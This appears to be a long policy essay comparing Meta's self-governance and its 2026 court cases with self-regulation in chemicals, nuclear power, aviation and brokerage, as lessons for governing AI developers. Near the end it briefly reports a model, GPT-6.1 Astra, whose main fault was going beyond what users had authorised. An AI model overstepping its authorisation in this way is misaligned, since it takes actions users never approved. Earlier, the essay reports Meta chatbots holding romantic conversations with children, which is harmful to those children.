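In 2018, Facebook (now Meta) faced a scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users without their consent. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had long been sceptical of regulation. With congressional hearings approaching, he told CNN that the question was now "what is the right regulation", according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*. He also conceded that new rules would be easier for a company of Facebook's size to follow than for a start-up. In 2021 he suggested to Congress that large platforms should keep Section 230 protection only if they had systems, as Facebook already did, for finding and removing unlawful content.

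In late 2018 Zuckerberg also proposed what became the Oversight Board, a panel of outside lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians that began taking cases in October 2020. Meta funds it through a trust, which started with $130 million, so that the company can't simply stop paying after a decision it dislikes. Meta's own charter for the board requires the company to follow decisions to keep or remove a post unless doing so would break the law, but no agency enforces this. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer in public but may reject.

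By the end of 2021, users had sent the board more than a million appeals. It had decided 20 cases, 14 of them against Meta. That is a fairly independent record for a body that Meta pays for, though the board ruled on almost none of the complaints it received.

The board's best-known decision, in May 2021, upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol but criticised the company for making it indefinite. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The board had asked Facebook 46 questions about the case. Facebook refused to answer seven, including questions about how its news feed had affected the reach of Trump's posts.

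Those refusals show the limits of the board's power. It could rule on particular posts, but it could not make Meta change its recommendation algorithm, remove a feature, check users' ages or release its research on teenagers. Losing a dispute over a single post does Meta little harm, whereas the design of the feed brings in its advertising revenue. The trials of 2026 were about design, users' ages and undisclosed research, all of which were outside the board's power.

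### The trials of 2026

Plaintiffs eventually avoided Section 230 by suing over how Meta had built its platforms rather than what users had posted there. A 20-year-old Californian, K.G.M., told Los Angeles County Superior Court that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications had hooked her as a child and worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026, the jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn of the danger. Jurors were told to ignore the content she had viewed, the Associated Press reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

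The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Meta filed an appeal in July and Google said it would appeal too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Thousands of similar suits are pending. In October, Meta settled with both teenage plaintiffs in the next Los Angeles test case, which left Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

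One day before the K.G.M. verdict, New Mexico won a different kind of case against Meta. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in state court in Santa Fe under a consumer protection law, with evidence from investigators who posed as children online. The jury found that Meta had made misleading statements about safety and had taken unfair advantage of children. The penalty was $375 million, the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. That equals about 16 hours of Meta's 2025 revenue, which *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg's social media products are harmful for children* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026) puts at $201 billion. Meta's shares rose after the verdict, and the company said it would appeal.

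In August, the judge in the same case, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026), he compared Meta to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its walls, which is a legal version of the externality argument. But Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he could not order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. The Los Angeles jury had just awarded damages over some of the same features. A Massachusetts court has also let design claims against Instagram proceed, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. Meta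 says it will appeal Biedscheid's ruling as well. Appeal courts will have to resolve these differences, and Meta could still win on the law.

In the largest child-safety case, a coalition of states accused Meta in federal court in California of designing its apps to addict children, hiding the risks and collecting data on children under 13. Meta denied the allegations but settled on 26 August, in the second week of trial. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) sets out the terms, which include up to $17 billion over ten years and a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. An external auditor will have broad access to company information and the right to talk to the attorneys general. The agreement needed the judge's approval.

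The $17 billion, spread over ten years, is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year. The auditor may matter more, because the Oversight Board never had comparable access. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules, the daily limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more, evidently because competition made Meta reluctant to go further alone.

#### What the company knew

The internal documents did Meta the most damage. One contained the line "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that the company had estimated that more than 4 million underage children were using Instagram, while Zuckerberg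 was telling Congress that it did not allow them.

Fox News' *Social media addiction trial resumes in LA* (2026) describes evidence that Zuckerberg and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, allowed filters imitating plastic surgery after 18 internal experts had warned against them. Mosseri also publicly promoted a safety feature called "Take a Break". According to an internal document described in the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026), 1.8% of teenagers used it.

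Zuckerberg testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and Meta said its critics were blaming it for problems with many causes. The company has a reasonable point about causation. K.G.M. had suffered abuse at home, the jury had to find only that negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, and the standard psychiatric manual doesn't list social media addiction as a disorder. The verdict also proves a little less about what the companies knew than some headlines implied. The question about YouTube in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) was whether the company knew or should "reasonably have known" of the danger. The evidence that Meta's public statements differed from its internal findings is much stronger than the evidence that Instagram made any particular child ill.

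A separate New Mexico privacy case bears most directly on self-regulation. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook promised its own comprehensive investigation. In October 2026, Judge Francis Mathew found that senior executives had pressed staff to keep its cost down and that the inquiry was deliberately ineffective, according to Mint's *43 million 'willful violations'*. Financial Express' *43 million violations, $25 billion penalty* reports that a jury had already found 26 of the 29 company statements it examined misleading. Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, about an eighth of a year's revenue, and Meta says it will appeal that too.

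### From Meta to AI developers

Khan argues that Meta's self-governance seemed intended mainly to head off government scrutiny, and that the trials then exposed what the company was hiding. In Khan's view, Washington would be foolish to accept the same offer of self-governance from AI executives.

One company is weak evidence about an industry, and critics choose Meta because it turned out badly. The timing of Meta's changes doesn't prove its motive either, since an honest company would also make changes after a scandal. But Khan's conclusion can hold whatever Meta's motive was. It requires that companies know things about harm that outsiders can't see, and that the threat of law makes promises attractive to them. Both are true of frontier developers. They hold records of users' conversations and results of unpublished tests, and the September 2026 accord is such a promise.

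Meta is itself an AI developer, so its record is direct evidence of how well AI developers regulate themselves. In 2025, Reuters reported on company documents showing that Meta's chatbots could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* adds that Biedscheid has ordered the company to prevent such conversations with children in the state. Most parents would have expected Meta to set that limit without a court order.

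Khan is less fair to Anthropic. She says Dario Amodei wants AI companies to police themselves, but he has asked for binding regulation. His co-founder Jack Clark doesn't think the industry can regulate itself, according to Reason.

Juries punished Meta for the gap between what it said and what it knew, whereas AI developers constantly talk about the dangers of their products. It would be hard to prove that a company hid a risk its chief executive describes on television. Still, a company can be frank about one risk and quiet about another. Warnings that a future model might help build a weapon bring no lawsuits today, but figures on how many current users become dependent on a chatbot might. Meta also talked a lot about safety while leaving out numbers like the 1.8%. Whether outsiders can check such numbers matters more than how pessimistic executives sound.

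### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers

The comparison is weakest on the legal exemption itself, because Section 230 protects a service from liability for other people's words and a chatbot composes its own. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, has said it will be no defence when ChatGPT creates unlawful content. According to GZERO Media, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same during a Supreme Court argument. He said that AI produces poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". His wording echoed the statute's list of what protected software may do.

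That list also includes reorganising and translating content, so developers can argue that a model only remixes text other people wrote. A Daily Journal article argues that this defence must fail when the false statement never existed before the chatbot produced it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people rearrange familiar words too, and can still commit libel. Immunity would be harsher here than it was for Zeran, who could at least in principle have sued whoever posted the advertisements. If a chatbot invents a libel and its developer is immune, the victim may have nobody to sue.

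Lower courts have so far distinguished between using AI to sort content and using it to make content. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform keeps its immunity when it moderates posts with generative AI. But in two cases against Meta, *Forrest* and *Bouck*, courts found that a platform whose AI tools help produce advertisements might not have this immunity, according to Crowell & Moring. The *Bouck* decision of March 2026 only let the case continue. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the court made no factual findings and that its ruling doesn't bind other courts.

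The best-known chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother blamed a companion chatbot for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed. Wondrasek, writing on a software company's blog, calls this the first federal ruling to treat AI output as a company's own product. But Character Technologies' main defence at that stage was the First Amendment, so the decision offers little guidance on Section 230.

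Some lawyers expect judges to protect AI companies anyway. One told Fortune (2025) that courts have extended Section 230 as far as possible and will continue to, for instance by protecting content-neutral algorithms. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, the law professor Goldman (2026) complains that courts tend to do the opposite and deny immunity to a service for merely "shaping" what others provide. Courts that take this approach would easily deny immunity to a chatbot.

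If the sceptics of immunity are right, AI developers already face the negligence and product liability claims that Meta escaped for most of its history. Meta would then be a poorer guide to how they will behave, because they have more to fear from the courts than it did. Their exposure to these claims would also support Khan's claim that existing law applies to them. Senator Josh Hawley tried to settle the question with a bill stating that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and the Senate did not pass it.

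## Chemicals, nuclear power and aircraft: industries that checked their own safety

Meta's record is an imperfect guide to AI accidents, because the harms that plaintiffs blamed on the company built up slowly and had several possible causes. A chemical plant, a reactor or an airliner can kill many people in a day, which is closer to what worries people about frontier AI. Companies in all three industries have done much of their own safety checking. Nuclear operators have probably done it well, but chemical companies did it poorly, at least for pollution, and Boeing's failures contributed to two crashes.

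### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already losing public support, and its favourable ratings fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies. Careless firms' mistakes therefore hurt the reputation of careful firms, and a careful firm could do little about it alone.

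The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. But King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes prescribed actions rather than results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a firm could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

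Each firm graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the form, with no outside check required. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

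#### What happened to pollution

King and Lenox published their test of the programme in 2000. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Of those firms, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The rest were the comparison group.

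They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what each plant would normally emit, given its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

Members were dirtier than comparable firms to begin with, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The gap in yearly improvement was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation. In a second comparison, using total emissions, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by only about 2.

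When King and Lenox looked at whether firms changed after joining or leaving the programme, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left in those years, so this check relied on little data. King and Lenox are fairly confident that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress, but cautious about saying it slowed that progress.

The main difficulty in all this research is that firms chose whether to join. The programme would look worse than it was if the dirtiest companies joined because they most needed the good publicity, and better if the companies that joined were already planning to clean up. The American Chemistry Council's *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (2024) has this problem. Its headline figure is a worker safety rate five times better than that of American manufacturing as a whole, but large chemical companies might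 well be safer than the average factory without any programme.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to get around this. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, and used the fact that a company joins Responsible Care with all of its plants at once. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Suppose local officials press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. Economists call the pressure in New Jersey an instrumental variable because it affects whether the Louisiana plant is a member but has no direct effect on that plant's pollution. For firms with only one plant, Gamper-Rabindran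 and Finger used other instruments, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

The study found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of the average decline.

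That result assumes that the pressure in New Jersey did not affect Louisiana in any other way. If Dow responded by moving its dirtiest work south, pollution in Louisiana would rise and the method would wrongly attribute the increase to Responsible Care. The researchers tested their instruments statistically, but such tests can miss a flaw that all the instruments share. The 15.9% figure is therefore somewhat doubtful, but it is much harder to argue that the programme reduced pollution, since neither team found that it did.

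King and Lenox suggest how a pollution programme could make pollution worse. Once every member displayed the same badge, regulators and campaigners found it harder to tell good companies from bad ones, so the bad ones were under less pressure to improve.

#### Accidents, and the later audits

The same programme seems to have done much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66. The size of the benefit is quite uncertain, but both estimates show that membership reduced accidents, and even the lower one implies savings of $180 million a year.

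A likely explanation is that companies had much more to gain from following the safety codes than the pollution code, as the externality argument predicts. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the pollution.

From 2005 the trade association required outside audits, and members had to complete their first by the end of 2007. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that the audits had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. These findings don't prove that the audits had no effect,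 particularly on accidents, which are rare enough that an effect would be hard to detect, but they do suggest that the audits didn't transform the programme.

The auditors' instructions probably explain a lot. In a draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that auditors checked whether a company had a management system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but not whether it met any particular level of emissions. A heavily polluting plant with good paperwork could pass. A kinder explanation, also in the draft, is that the law had caught up. In 1988, government rules covered 13% of what Responsible Care asked for, and by 2002 they covered 75%, so there was less left for a voluntary programme to add.

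The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions, relative to output, by 39% since 2017. That may be a real achievement, but without figures for comparable non-members it is hard to tell how much Responsible Care contributed.

### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody, but it halted the expansion of American nuclear power for decades. The utilities that owned reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every company with a licence to run a commercial reactor has belonged to it ever since.

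In *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known account of INPO, Joseph Rees considers it a surprising success. The title describes the utilities' situation after 1979. Another meltdown anywhere could have closed everyone's reactors, so each company's future depended on its worst-run competitor. That gave them a reason to cooperate, but the chemical industry had much the same reason after Bhopal. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that when the whole industry shares the consequences of failure, each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others. INPO's methods made it difficult for utilities to do this.

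#### How an inspection leads to pressure

INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. A plant receives a major visit about every two years. The larger reviews, which follow the standards of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, bring 18 to 25 specialists, including staff from other utilities. They watch operators deal with simulated emergencies and examine areas such as maintenance and fire protection. They compare what they see with INPO's standards, which often go beyond federal rules. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 overall and tells the utility's chief executive the results in person.

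The chief executives also hear about each other's plants at a mandatory meeting on the evaluations, which Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes. INPO's head has traditionally gone through the grades there, and executives from the weak plants must explain to their peers what went wrong and what they plan to do. Michael Morris, who then chaired American Electric Power, said this kept his attention on his company's two reactors, and that he knew less about some of its coal plants. Embarrassment works well here because the other executives run reactors too, so they are much harder to fool about reactor maintenance than a journalist would be.

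INPO also sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own collectively, and a poor grade raises what a member pays for coverage. If a utility won't fix a serious problem, INPO can bypass the chief executive and go to the board of directors, and finally suspend the company's membership. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident, and a company that its peers had expelled and its insurer no longer trusted would struggle to get it.

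The last step is referral to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. King and Lenox borrow Rees's phrase for the agency's role, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it first tells the utility to report the violation. If the utility doesn't, INPO must make sure the NRC is told. King and Lenox note that INPO had also twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

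The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the reactors to close. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning assessment, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure had failed while the plant was running and the owners had little to lose by ignoring it, but it worked once the government had stopped the plant from earning money.

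INPO's work is closer to co-regulation in one area, the training of plant staff. Federal law requires proper training, and the NRC accepts INPO's accreditation system as meeting this requirement. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, reports that five people decide each accreditation case and that three must come from outside the utilities.

#### How much safer, and because of whom

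American reactors run far better than they did in 1980, when they produced about 60% of the electricity they could have. By 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years. INPO reported in January 2025 that workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates were close to their all-time lows. The country's large commercial reactors had one meltdown, in 1979, during their first few hundred reactor-years, and no American power reactor has melted down in the more than 4,000 reactor-years since. An accident rate based on one event is very uncertain, but this is at least encouraging.

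INPO can't take all the credit for the improvement. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* notes that the accident also led to more federal regulation and stricter enforcement, so INPO and a tougher NRC arrived together and their effects are hard to separate. Even the industry's own lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits a strong independent regulator alongside INPO and the utilities' own safety culture in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). Owners also closed some of the worst plants, and electricity deregulation gave others a stronger financial reason to keep their reactors running. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the methods economists used on Responsible Care won't work here.

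INPO has also missed safety problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the high-pressure water inside. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in years of inspections. INPO began special visits to look for this kind of leakage only in 2003, after the damage had been found.

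Outsiders also have trouble checking INPO's claims, because it keeps each plant's results secret. INPO wants to halve the number of serious equipment and operating failures by 2030. In January 2025 it called this goal "challenging" and mentioned a rise in emergency reactor shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024. A year later Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year, which could be true despite the rise in shutdowns.

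INPO defends keeping its grades secret by arguing that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if their words could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. That seems right. The secrecy would still be a serious objection if INPO were the only inspector, but the NRC also inspects plants and publishes its findings, so people who live near a reactor don't have to rely on grades they can't see.

### Aircraft: Boeing's staff as government inspectors

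For decades, federal aviation regulators have let engineers approve parts of their own employers' designs, and until 2018 this practice, called delegated certification, had a good reputation. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which was looking for ways to make oil drilling safer, praised it as an example of industry and government "sharing" experts. The commission noted that airliners had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s but only four or five by the early 1990s, when there were at least ten times as many flights.

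The practical case for delegation is strong. In 2019, the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. The best aircraft engineers also tend to work for aircraft companies, and Gavoor makes the same point about AI.

Delegation had changed by the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX. Earlier, the FAA chose individual engineers at the company and dealt with them directly. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit that acted for the FAA, and Boeing's managers chose its members. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45. For each part of a new aircraft, Boeing proposed how it would show that the design met the rules, and the FAA decided whether to review that plan itself or hand it back to Boeing's unit. By late 2016, the FAA had handed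 back 79 of the MAX's 91 plans.

#### What the FAA did not know

To compete quickly with a new Airbus, Boeing put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

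Boeing originally designed MCAS to operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the tail's stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The new version relied on a single sensor on the side of the nose, so one faulty part could make the aircraft dive.

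The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the new version of MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. Boeing's chief technical pilot had asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed, still believing it was the earlier, milder version. Boeing had a financial reason to want a short manual. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without expensive simulator sessions, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the sessions were required.

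A House of Representatives committee that investigated the MAX found more damaging evidence against delegation itself. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but none of them told the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of such employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure. They were doing a government job, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

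On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. All 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way and killed another 157 people, bringing the total to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA followed two days after China and kept it grounded for 20 months.

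The government made its own mistake when it let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, which makes it harder to blame Boeing alone. The blame within Boeing is also somewhat unclear. In 2021 the company admitted in a deal with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. But a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot the following year.

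#### The 2020 law, and delegation since

Congress pushed for more delegation in a law that President Trump signed in October 2018, weeks before the first crash. It then restricted delegation in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each employee whom a company chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and give those employees contacts inside the agency. A company that interferes with their work can be fined. For critical design features, the FAA can't delegate its findings until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

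Congress kept delegation, presumably because it wasn't willing to pay for 10,000 more inspectors. Instead, it tried to make Boeing's engineers answer more to the FAA and less to their managers. This has only partly worked. An expert panel that the law set up reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still punish them through pay and layoffs.

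A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The mistake was in manufacturing, not design approval, so it isn't direct evidence of how the new law works. The FAA limited Boeing's production after the accident. It had already stopped letting Boeing sign the final safety certificate for each new MAX and 787, and was inspecting those aircraft itself.

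The FAA has since begun to give some of that trust back. In mid-2025 it renewed for three years Boeing's authority to act on its behalf. That September, it let Boeing resume signing certificates for some of these aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. This seems sensible, because the FAA can compare Boeing's weeks with its own and will notice if Boeing's inspectors start finding fewer faults.

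### Would the nuclear model work for AI?

Defenders of AI self-regulation would like the industry to regulate itself as nuclear operators do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Whether AI developers could do so depends on several conditions that nuclear operators had and that the chemical and aircraft industries at least partly lacked.

The most important factor is probably a regulator that can close a plant. Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes get their power to discipline members from outside, either from campaign groups or from the threat of government action. Offshore oil provides some further evidence. The oil spill commission found that the death rate per hour worked between 2004 and 2009 was more than four times higher in American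 waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies drilled in both. It blamed the differing regulatory systems and cultures. No American statute gives an agency the kind of power over frontier models that the NRC has over reactors, so an INPO for AI would have no such regulator behind it. The safety pledges that AI companies have signed since 2023 look more like early Responsible Care than INPO.

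The FAA had plenty of legal power, though, and the MAX crashed anyway. It lacked information because it depended on people who worked for Boeing. INPO's inspectors are more independent, but not completely, since utility executives sit on its board and about a third of its technical staff are on loan from the industry. Still, an inspector usually judges somebody else's plant and doesn't need a promotion from its manager. At AI companies, most of the people who decide whether a model is safe are in the same position as Boeing's engineers. To their credit, OpenAI's safety staff did stop GPT-6.1 Astra, but they are independent only as long as their bosses want them to be. Inspectors from rival developers would fix this problem, but they would see valuable secrets.

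Nuclear utilities worried less about secrets because they hardly competed. When they founded INPO, most had a local monopoly and sold power at state-approved prices, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to maintain a pump. Frontier developers, like the utilities, are few, which makes it easier to notice a company that isn't doing its share. They also have some reason to fear one another's accidents, since a disaster with one model could bring strict rules for everyone. But a smaller failure at one developer mostly sends its customers to another, so developers have less interest in one another's safety than the utilities had.

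It also matters whether the body that sets the standards lobbies for the industry. In nuclear power, INPO stays out of lobbying to protect its credibility. In oil, the American Petroleum Institute wrote the safety standards and was also the industry's chief lobbyist. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". The government copied many of them into its own rules. The AI industry could easily avoid this mistake by keeping the two jobs in separate organisations. A regulator on Wall Street's model could work that way from the start.

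Safety will be harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power or chemicals. Unexpected reactor shutdowns are easy to identify, and engineers have counted them for decades. Researchers could expose Responsible Care's weakness only because a law made factories report their emissions. AI developers mostly choose which of their models' failures to count and publish, and there is less agreement about which failures predict a catastrophe. External auditors may therefore, like Responsible Care's, be able to check that a company has a safety process but not whether its models are safe.

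The contrast between accidents and pollution in the chemical industry suggests that AI companies will be good at fixing faults that annoy customers, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's main fault, which was going beyond what users had authorised. It also suggests that the companies will have less reason to spend money on dangers that fall mainly on strangers, such as a criminal using a model to attack a hospital.

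Nuclear operators were also lucky that their first big accident frightened the whole industry into reform without killing anyone. They then had decades to improve reactors, which changed slowly. AI developers replace their models within months, and the accident that persuades them to inspect each other may do more harm.

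## An industry-funded regulator for AI on the model of Wall Street's

In 2026, three frontier developers and the US Treasury looked to stockbroking instead of nuclear power for a model of AI regulation. Like INPO, the brokers' regulator FINRA is funded by the industry it polices, but it publishes its penalties and needs the SEC's approval to change its rules. Most people who propose a "FINRA for AI" want to use the industry's money and expertise, but they disagree about how much of the government's role to keep.

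### How FINRA works

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC, and a 1938 amendment let brokers form associations to regulate themselves under SEC supervision. The association they formed merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to become FINRA. *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) presents this history as President Roosevelt's wise alternative to nationalising the banks. The comparison is a little loose, because Roosevelt didn't leave banks to regulate themselves. They kept their government examiners and gained a federal deposit insurer.

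Until 1983 a broker could choose direct supervision by the SEC. Now almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join FINRA, which says it oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. The firms pay fees that rise with their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA's examiners inspect their records, and it can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million in compensation. A firm that objects to a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

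FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The think tank adds that the balance can still shift towards the industry if public members develop conflicts of interest.

The brokers' association failed badly in the 1990s, when it both ran the Nasdaq market and policed it. Two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed in price data that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between buying and selling prices, which was the dealers' profit, at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for neglecting evidence that dealers were coordinating their prices.

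FINRA also missed the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, who both ran member firms. A committee of its board found in 2009 that at least five sources had warned FINRA about Stanford between 2003 and 2005. But the SEC, a government agency, also failed to stop either man in time, so these cases don't show that a government regulator would have done better.

Some conservatives have the opposite complaint, that FINRA has too much power for a private body. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls that the magazine published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier, but goes on to support an AI version. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI regulator that tried to block a release on its own authority could face a similar challenge.

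### Google's FARO

Mark Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. Within three months, Google, the head of its AI laboratory and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent all wanted one, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

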